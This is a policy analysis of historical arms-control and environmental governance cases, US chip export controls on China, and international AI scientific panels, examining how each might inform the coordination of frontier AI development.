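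Poorer countries could still reasonably object that they had not caused the damage. The protocol gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' additional costs. The fund's budget for its first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A non-member could also avoid the trade restrictions by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits. A different OECD study, on the protocol itself, discusses illegal trade as a compliance problem, so the restrictions did not stop the trade completely.

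It is disputed whether the protocol created the substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had studied alternatives in the 1970s. On a sceptical reading, it already had replacements in view and welcomed a ban that would let it replace a cheap commodity with more profitable products, so the protocol was credited with a change that industry was already willing to make. But DuPont had cut back that research around 1980 because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it said that alternatives could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It did not commit to ending CFC production until March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol, as evidence linking CFCs to ozone loss was mounting.

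The sceptics are right that the chemistry was partly known, but a known molecule still needs a factory, toxicity tests and buyers to become a product, and regulation supplied the buyers. The stronger evidence that policy made substitution possible comes from the companies that used CFCs. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with them. Many switched to water-based cleaning or to soldering methods that needed no cleaning, and the protocol's technical panels helped spread these methods between firms. DuPont had no replacement product to sell to customers that had stopped cleaning their boards. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, nine years after the signing, and poorer countries had until 2010.

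### A monitoring network that came before the treaty

A ban on nuclear tests depends on being able to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear test to contain all its radioactive products. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also built the country's bombs, announced that instruments had detected the shock only up to 400 km away. After scientists protested, the Commission revised the figure to 3,700 km. Console (2025), one of the seismologists who later worked on the problem, tells this history in *The GSE Story*.

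In Geneva in 1958, experts from both blocs agreed that nuclear tests in the air and the oceans would be easy to detect, but that only seismic waves could reveal a deep underground test. The British proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which would have correctly identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, about 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Governments never built the network. In 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground, so the treaty covered the places where the experts had expected little difficulty detecting tests.

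After another expert meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce progress. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate and a consistent agenda. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group had to specify a monitoring network but did not have to settle whether a test ban was a good idea.

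At first, analysts at each station read the arrival time and strength of every signal off a paper record, and their national centres sent the results by telex. The group ran its first global trial in 1984. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed that countries also exchange the full recordings, which were far larger, and they did so over satellite links in a second trial in 1991. A third began in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and over 50 countries took part. The treaty opened for signature in 1996. North and Stead report that the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over from the prototype in February 2000.

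Seismic waves occur naturally and many of the stations already existed, but the group created the common formats, the working data centres and a record of performance produced jointly by rival governments. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for seismic monitoring then being ahead of the treaty's three other detection methods, although Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary and not a neutral judge.

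The network could not produce the political will for a ban. The group worked for about 17 years before treaty negotiations began, and the Cold War had to end first. The treaty has still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other required states have not ratified it. Even so, the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring* reports that the network is 90% complete, and that there were more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. Monitoring can't fully explain that drop, since Moscow, London and Washington had all stopped testing by the end of 1992.

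### Limiting producers of bombs and of codes

The earliest and most ambitious attempt to limit the number of nuclear producers came in 1946, when an American report proposed that a United Nations authority become, in effect, the only producer. The authority would own and run all mining, refining and production of the materials that can fuel a bomb, distribute fuel to power plants and inspect them. A history of the episode, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, finds that such radical schemes can win wide support, but that the support can be "tenuous and fleeting". Fear of another war and the prestige of the atomic scientists helped make the idea official policy.

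The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, would have denied any country a veto over punishments and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It was already developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and would have had to open its territory to inspection before the United States gave up its weapons. The plan might have created several conditions for success at once, but only if the Soviet Union, which had the most to lose, had agreed before any smaller step had given it a reason to.

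A series of smaller steps eventually limited the producers. In the 1950s and 1960s, suppliers began to sell reactors and fuel on condition that the buyer accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, made inspection a general condition of nuclear exports. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers began to meet the next year and published common guidelines in 1978. They needed common rules because a buyer could otherwise buy from whichever seller set the weakest conditions.

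Inspection also improved after failures. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors originally focused on the sites countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. After its programme was discovered in 1991, governments strengthened the system, and in 1997 they agreed on a model protocol that gave inspectors wider access. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, and notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones.

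This condition partly predated policy, because bomb material is very hard to make, which gave suppliers something to control. But supplier controls don't explain why the many countries that could have made it anyway held back. Alliances gave many of them less reason to want a bomb. The controls could at most delay a determined government. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, tested a weapon in 2006. Secrecy and denial are "waning assets", according to the excerpts in AI Safety Fundamentals' collection, because other countries industrialise and information spreads.

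Encryption is an example of export controls on a technology that requires no scarce material. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home had 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many possibilities as the 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computer time.

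The controls could not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Foreign companies could also write their own software from published mathematics. American firms lost sales to them and lobbied against the rules, and online shopping gave many other businesses a reason to want strong encryption. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. The controls had probably slowed the adoption of strong encryption for some years, which may have helped intelligence agencies. They also left weak code in ordinary software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it. Like encryption software, and unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied and sent over the internet.

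### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Chemical and biological weapons are useful to compare because governments tried similar methods to control both. Talks on a chemical weapons ban were under way by the late 1960s, and commercial plants were one of the main obstacles. Pesticide and plastics factories use some of the ingredients needed for nerve gas, and their owners worried about trade secrets.

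From 1988, governments ran trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries to find out what inspectors needed to see and what a company could safely hide. Britain also practised short-notice inspections at military sites. This work helped develop "managed access", under which a host may cover equipment or switch off screens but must still find another way to answer the inspectors' questions. In September 1989, government and industry representatives from many countries met in Canberra, where chemical companies declared their support for a ban on chemical weapons. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

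The trials turned the chemical industry's general fear of inspections into specific objections that negotiators could address, often by limiting the inspections, as Vaynman and Volpe describe. The trials did not make companies want inspectors, but policy also gave them a reason to prefer membership, because the convention restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies lobbied the US Senate to ratify the convention. The long-standing taboo against poison gas, and Iraq's use of it in the 1980s, presumably also discouraged open opposition.

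Negotiators hoped to do something similar for the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force since 1975 without any inspections. An expert group examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. Formal talks on a protocol began in 1995, and some countries held practice visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the whole approach in July 2001, when the text was nearly complete. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk.

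The difference was probably due partly to politics and partly to the technology. A new American administration was sceptical of the protocol, while many of its allies were ready to accept it. American drug and biotechnology companies never supported inspections as the chemical industry had. Inspection was also harder for biological weapons. A military stock of nerve gas takes tons of recognisable ingredients, so the chemical treaty could list substances and set quantities above which a plant must report. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity in equipment that also makes vaccines, and the operator can clean up before inspectors arrive. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each improvement in detection meant giving up a great deal of secrecy. More trial inspections might have reduced that loss, but they probably could not have given biologists an equivalent of the chemical lists.

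### How long the successes took

The answer depends on when one starts counting. These dates run from the first serious attempt or the start of the deliberate work until the condition was working or legally in force.

| Condition | Start | In place | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker rules that any port can check | 1954: first discharge convention | 1983: equipment rules in force | 29 |
| Substitutes for CFCs | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 1996: rich countries end nearly all production | 9 |
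| A way to detect underground tests | 1976: expert group | 1995: full-scale trial | 19 |
| Common conditions for nuclear sales | 1957: international inspectorate founded | 1978: supplier guidelines | 21 |
| Inspections the chemical industry accepts | 1988: trial inspections | 1997: convention in force | 9 |

In all five cases, policy relied on something physical, such as a ship, a factory or a shock wave in the ground. Encryption offered nothing comparable, and biological weapons offered very little. Policy made these things easier to inspect or more expensive to misuse, but did not create a bottleneck where none existed.

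Most of the successes also had the backing of powerful governments that controlled something others needed, whether ports, markets or reactor fuel. The seismologists' work is the exception. Sweden had no such leverage, and its researchers started the work by giving the superpowers a technical task that committed neither to a ban.

Progress was uneven and often sped up after a shock. The *Torrey Canyon* spilled 120,000 tons of oil off England in 1967, and within six years governments had replaced the tanker convention. The nuclear suppliers agreed on their guidelines within four years of India's test. Nobody could have scheduled these shocks, but in both cases governments already had a weaker set of rules to strengthen. Baker recommends preparing for AI in the same way, by setting up an initial, incomplete verification system with enough legal authority that governments could close its gaps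 quickly once they wanted to.

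## Can export controls keep the number of frontier developers small?

Nuclear suppliers could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because every weapon needs material that few countries can make. Governments can exert similar control over the chips that train AI models, though not over the model weights. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, updated them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls' stated purpose is national security, so keeping the number of frontier developers small would be a side effect.

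Rules are easier to agree on and keep when few developers are involved. The relevant developers are those within a certain number of months of the best model, which excludes most of the thousands of companies that sell AI products. The right number of months depends on what a government wants to do. If it wants the leading companies to stop for six months while it studies a dangerous new capability, any developer less than six months behind could overtake them during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, lag by four months. That puts China's leading developers close enough to overtake, which they would not be with a lag of nine months.

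Chip export controls don't limit the number of American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and any new American rival can buy as many chips as they can pay for. If anything, the controls leave more chips for them. At best, the controls mean that only one government has to agree instead of two. That could still matter a great deal. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic argues that the United States can safely slow its own frontier developers only if China slows down too.

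### From the lithography machine to the rented chip

Chipmaking depends on machines that very few countries can build. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan add 89% of the value in the equipment market, according to figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. It cannot sell China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it still sells and services older ones there. In December 2024, the Bureau added more equipment to its list in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, along with the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to fetch data quickly.

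Foundries make chips that other companies have designed. A Chinese firm could set up a shell company abroad and order AI chips from a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. One rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. A later Commerce Department rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (16 November 2026), leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country.

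For finished chips, the controls depend on the model and the destination. Nvidia is not allowed to sell its Blackwell chips to China. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the older H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. An exporter has to certify that its sales won't delay American orders, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

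The biggest change in November restricted remote access to computing power. The Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power.

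That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 has a score of about 15,800, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The low limit makes sense because customers can split their work. Some experts consulted for *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) thought a developer might spread one job over about ten clusters, so a regulator would need to set its threshold at a tenth of the size it cared about. Ten rentals just under the new limit would add up to only 7,600 H200s, whereas frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more. The rule also counts linked data centres as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days,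 until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The United States has no comparable standing control on the models themselves. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted exports of some model weights, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule removed it. The government did block foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

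Congress is considering four bills that would close some of the remaining gaps.

| Step | What is still open | Pending bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Sales and servicing of older ASML machines | MATCH Act: press allies to match US controls |
| Finished chips | The executive can permit Blackwell sales at any time | AI OVERWATCH Act: write the ban into law for at least 18 months |
| Finished chips | Officials lose track of chips after the sale | Chip Security Act: require tracking and reports of suspected misuse |
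| Rented access | Renting is only partly under control | Remote Access Security Act: extend export law to cloud services |

Export rules cover goods that leave the country, so one gap is that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Days later, it was in doubt whether the package would still include the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego called the act too broad, and it may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to stop the bill. Xinhua's *European allies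 oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch position. The United States has strong control over chipmaking only while these allies cooperate.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

American chips have reached Chinese developers in three ways. Smugglers moved restricted chips into China, overseas data centres legally rented them out, and the US government licensed some sales.

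The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell legal trade from smuggling. McGuire reconstructs its rise from press reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought chips worth billions. Sellers needed no licence because, on paper, their customer was Singaporean.

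Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US restrictions. Because Aivres is in the United States, sellers don't need a licence to supply it.

The case became public in November 2026, when leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau, and had delayed sanctions for months. The department restricted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November. Huang resigned but soon returned to the job. He told senators on 3 December that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips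 might be reaching China, but had not known that Megaspeed was diverting any. Nobody has established how many chips Megaspeed received or where they are now.

Estimates of the total are necessarily rough. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they use. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is

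1,500,000 kW / 2 kW = 750,000 chips

at the low end, and a million at the high end.

The public evidence comes from customs data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. China lists goods by where they were made and Taiwan lists them by where they go first, so the gap shows how much travels through other countries. The same customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which fits AI servers much better. This is good evidence of a large indirect trade in AI hardware. The 1.5-gigawatt figure, however, rests on SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders can't check.

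The licensed route could have been about as large. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. None had arrived by late February, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), and shipments had halted by November. Beijing also limited the trade, reportedly by making some buyers purchase Chinese chips as well.

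### Have the controls held China back?

American firms designed the chips behind 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, American Action Forum reports. That figure overstates the American lead because it is based on who designed the chips, not who uses them. Rhodium Group finds that the compute installed in the United States is about six times what is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

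After four years of export controls, Chinese models are only about four months behind the frontier. That is a modest result, but it does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be with unlimited chips. The developers seem to think that compute matters. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could grow to nine months. These forecasts come from people with a stake in the matter or from those who interviewed them, and there are no measurements yet from after the November rule.

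Chinese chipmakers have grown in the meantime. Huawei's share of world AI compute is still small but rising, and software developers have adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro to run on its Ascend chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, reported about 10% more capacity in September than a year earlier, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Most of that capacity makes ordinary chips, though. An industry expert quoted in the article says the most advanced lithography machines are the remaining bottleneck.

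### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how the compute gap would develop under two American policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it ends rented access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium estimates that the gap in 2027 would be 6x under the transactional policy and 12x under strict enforcement.

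A simple formula helps to explain these numbers. Call American compute *U*, the compute from China's own chips *D*, and the foreign compute that reaches Chinese developers *F*. The gap is then

gap = *U* / (*D* + *F*)

If *U* stays the same, the gap doubles only if *D* + *F* halves. Rhodium's estimate therefore implies that about half of the compute available to Chinese developers comes from sources that strict enforcement would remove. This fits the evidence on smuggling and rental fairly well.

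By 2030, the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make. The numbers in brackets are Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute.

| Gap in 2030 | Chinese output grows slowly | Chinese output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5x (20) | 3x (33) |
| Strict enforcement | 17x (6) | 5x (20) |

The range from 17x to 5x overstates how much the effect of enforcement depends on Chinese output. According to the figures in brackets, strict enforcement removes about 14 units of Chinese compute if output grows slowly and about 13 if it grows fast. The ratio reaches 17x in the slow case because 14 units are most of what China would otherwise have. Faster Chinese production adds back roughly as much compute as enforcement removes, so by 2030 Chinese production matters about as much as US policy.

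The main disagreement about the controls is whether strict enforcement would make Chinese output grow faster. If Chinese output would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns of the table. If strict enforcement makes it grow fast while a transactional policy would keep it slow, the comparison is between the bottom right and top left cells, and the gap is 5x in both. Even then, strict enforcement would give the United States a much larger lead for a few years, since the gap in 2027 would be 12x instead of 7x.

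Restrictions on chips and rented access therefore decide which row applies, while restrictions on chipmaking machines can influence the column. This makes the dispute over ASML more important for 2030 than the dispute over Malaysian data centres. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House keep the government from committing to either.

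A larger compute gap lengthens the lag between models, but less than one might think. Suppose that each side's effective compute, counting both more chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor *q* every year, and that the follower has 1/*g* of the leader's. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, when *q*ᴸ = *g*, so

*L* = ln *g* / ln *q*

Doubling *g* therefore adds ln 2 / ln *q* years, which is six months if *q* is 4 and less than four months if *q* is 10. Adding this to a four-month lag gives a total of eight to ten months, close to the nine that Ahmed reports. A lag that long would put Chinese developers outside a six-month window but still within a twelve-month one.

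The formula is crude, partly because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one developer can use for one model. It also predicts a lag of nine months for a gap of 6x and a *q* of 10, about twice the lag that Epoch AI measured. Chinese developers are evidently making up some of the difference by other means.

### Self-reliance, algorithms and distillation

Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls push China to build its own chips, and that the United States loses the influence it gets from selling China American ones. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst quoted by Tao, expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to domestic chips. Tang and Tran think the H200 sales strengthened China's AI companies, but they concede that each new condition on American chips gives China another reason to do without them. Controls can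 therefore shorten the period in which China depends on American chips, and they work because of that dependence.

Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence against Huang's view. When Washington offered H200s in January, China rationed them to protect its chipmakers. It apparently wants to become self-reliant whether or not the United States sells. Controls probably increase demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei already has a large home market and government support. Manufacturing limits its output, and selling H200s to China does not make manufacturing harder.

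Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls aim at the wrong target. Developers now make much of their progress through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running models, and DeepSeek built highly competitive models despite its limited hardware. This is a good reason to expect followers to stay fairly close, but a weaker reason to think that chips no longer matter, because a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms to go further. When DeepSeek built its models, it and its Chinese rivals could also rent American chips abroad.

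Distillation is harder for chip controls to address because it lets a follower copy some of what the leader's compute has produced. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a report published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. A chip rule can't stop this, but the companies that own the models can restrict suspicious customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American developers doing so in November, as the government acted on chips. The companies have a commercial motive to continue, but they also want paying customers around the world, and a determined user can gain access through some of them.

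In February 2026, Brookings gave a different reason for loosening the controls: AI progress had plateaued, so a delay of a few years would gain the United States little. Progress has since sped up, so that premise no longer holds and each month of delay is worth more.

The Cold War precedent supports export controls as a means of delay. American Action Forum notes that the Western allies' joint export controls slowed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology without preventing it. It advises treating chip controls as a way to slow China down, not to stop it. Such a delay is useful if governments can use the extra time.

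### How quickly controls act and how easily they end

Export controls can affect the chip market within weeks. The November rule took effect three days after its release. By early December, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, banks had paused loans for data centres, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The effect on models takes longer because smuggled chips keep working and a model already in training may not need new ones. It should begin to show in models released in 2027. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to work, though a ban on servicing the machines could hurt existing factories sooner.

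The effect then fades as Chinese factories improve and people find new ways around the rules. The rental business, for example, grew up around a ban on sales. If Rhodium is right, fast growth in Chinese output could erase most of the advantage from strict enforcement by 2030, but much of it could last beyond then if output grows slowly.

Governments can also undo a control as fast as they impose it, and the American record since 2025 is not encouraging:

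- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- In September 2025 the Bureau extended its restrictions to the affiliates of companies on its blacklists. About six weeks later, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded in the *Federal Register*, it suspended the change for a year.
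- In June 2026 the government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, less than three weeks later, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports.

Some of these reversals may have been sensible, but together they make it hard to plan around a control that depends on the executive alone. They also give allies a reason to hesitate, since the Dutch government could give up a fifth of ASML's revenue only to see Washington reverse its policy a year later.

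An act of Congress would be harder to undo, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would keep at least the Blackwell ban in place for 18 months. An agreement among the supplier countries, like the nuclear suppliers' common guidelines, would probably last longer. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has offered to coordinate with Washington "through dialogue and on an equal footing". The MATCH Act, the bill now most likely to be delayed, would instead press the allies to follow American rules.

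## Can an international scientific panel produce agreement about the risks?

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines would find it easier to keep common export rules if they agreed on the danger of AI. No event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced them of it, so governments have tried the slower method of asking a group of scientists to review the evidence and report where the scientists agree.

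A panel's report could produce agreement at three levels: scientists might agree on what the evidence shows, and governments might accept those findings as facts and then agree on what to do. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. For example, nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and almost every government has accepted this in writing, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

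### When governments listen to scientists

Researchers call a review of this kind an assessment. Ronald Mitchell, the political scientist who compared the rules for oil tankers, has also studied when assessments have an effect. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) argue that an assessment changes people's minds or behaviour if they see it as salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (the product of a fair process that took their interests into account). *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell 2006), a later book that compares assessments of several environmental problems, stresses the same three qualities.

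Credibility matters most for agreement among scientists. A government deciding whether to accept findings by foreign scientists will also ask who chose them and who paid. Ministers who accept the findings may still ignore them if they aren't relevant to an upcoming decision. Because the three qualities depend on the audience, the same report can persuade officials in Brussels but not in Washington.

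The three qualities can also conflict. If governments edit the text, they are more likely to consider it fair, but outsiders may trust the science less. Clark and colleagues therefore look at the institution's rules, such as who takes part and which questions it covers, because those rules determine how it balances the three.

### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. For the next decade scientists could not agree on how much ozone would disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, over 16% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1986 an international assessment by about 150 scientists gave negotiators a common text, including evidence that the amount of the main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years.

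Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on the cause of the most alarming observation, a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. British scientists had reported the hole in 1985, but some researchers blamed chlorine and others blamed winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying through the hole during the final negotiations, and the mission's scientists announced evidence implicating chlorine from CFCs two weeks after the signing.

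The treaty made up for this by requiring governments to review its limits at least every four years, each time after new expert assessments. Climate negotiators also had regular assessments, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988.

| Assessment | What governments did next |
|---|---|
| Ozone, 1986: CFC levels are rising fast | 1987: agreed to halve CFCs |
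| Ozone, 1988–89: CFCs cause the Antarctic hole | 1990: agreed to end production by 2000 |
| Ozone, 1991: ozone is also falling over populated regions | 1992: moved the end date to 1996 |
| Climate, 1990 | 1992: signed a convention without binding cuts |
| Climate, 1995 | 1997: agreed binding cuts for rich countries, which the United States never ratified |
| Climate, 2013–14 | 2015: let each country set its own target, in Paris |
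| Climate, 2021–23 | 2023: called for a transition away from fossil fuels |

The climate reports are at least as thorough as the ozone reports, and governments have a larger role in them, so the quality of the science doesn't explain the difference. A handful of companies made most CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and trade rules penalised countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Governments can learn from an assessment that a harm is real, but that doesn't make the harm any cheaper to prevent. Climate policy might have been weaker still without the IPCC, but nobody can test this.

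AI resembles both ozone depletion and climate change. Few developers work at the frontier, just as few companies made CFCs, but AI, like fossil fuels, is extremely valuable and has no obvious substitute. If cost explains most of why governments did more about ozone than about climate change, even an excellent AI panel may persuade governments to accept the facts but not to act on them.

### Who writes the AI reports

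Two international bodies now assess AI. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. The writers had the final say over the text. The United States backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but it is not named in the final version.

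The United Nations created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United States objected strongly to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote, which it lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

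| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments approve the text? | No, their nominees only comment | No | Yes, they go through the summary line by line |
| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, except military AI | Climate science, effects and responses |

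Governments argued over how much control to keep over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke). The bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. The panel can therefore work much faster than the IPCC, but no government has approved its findings. A minister can ignore them more easily than an IPCC summary, because rejecting the summary means explaining why the country's own delegates accepted it.

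The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI. This probably made the panel easier to create, but it leaves out military uses, which rival governments have strong reasons to fear.

The panel's independence from companies is harder to judge. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, find no evidence of capture, but object that the panel has not published its members' interests or how much it received from its donors, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Dignum is not an opponent of the idea of a panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

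### What the reports found

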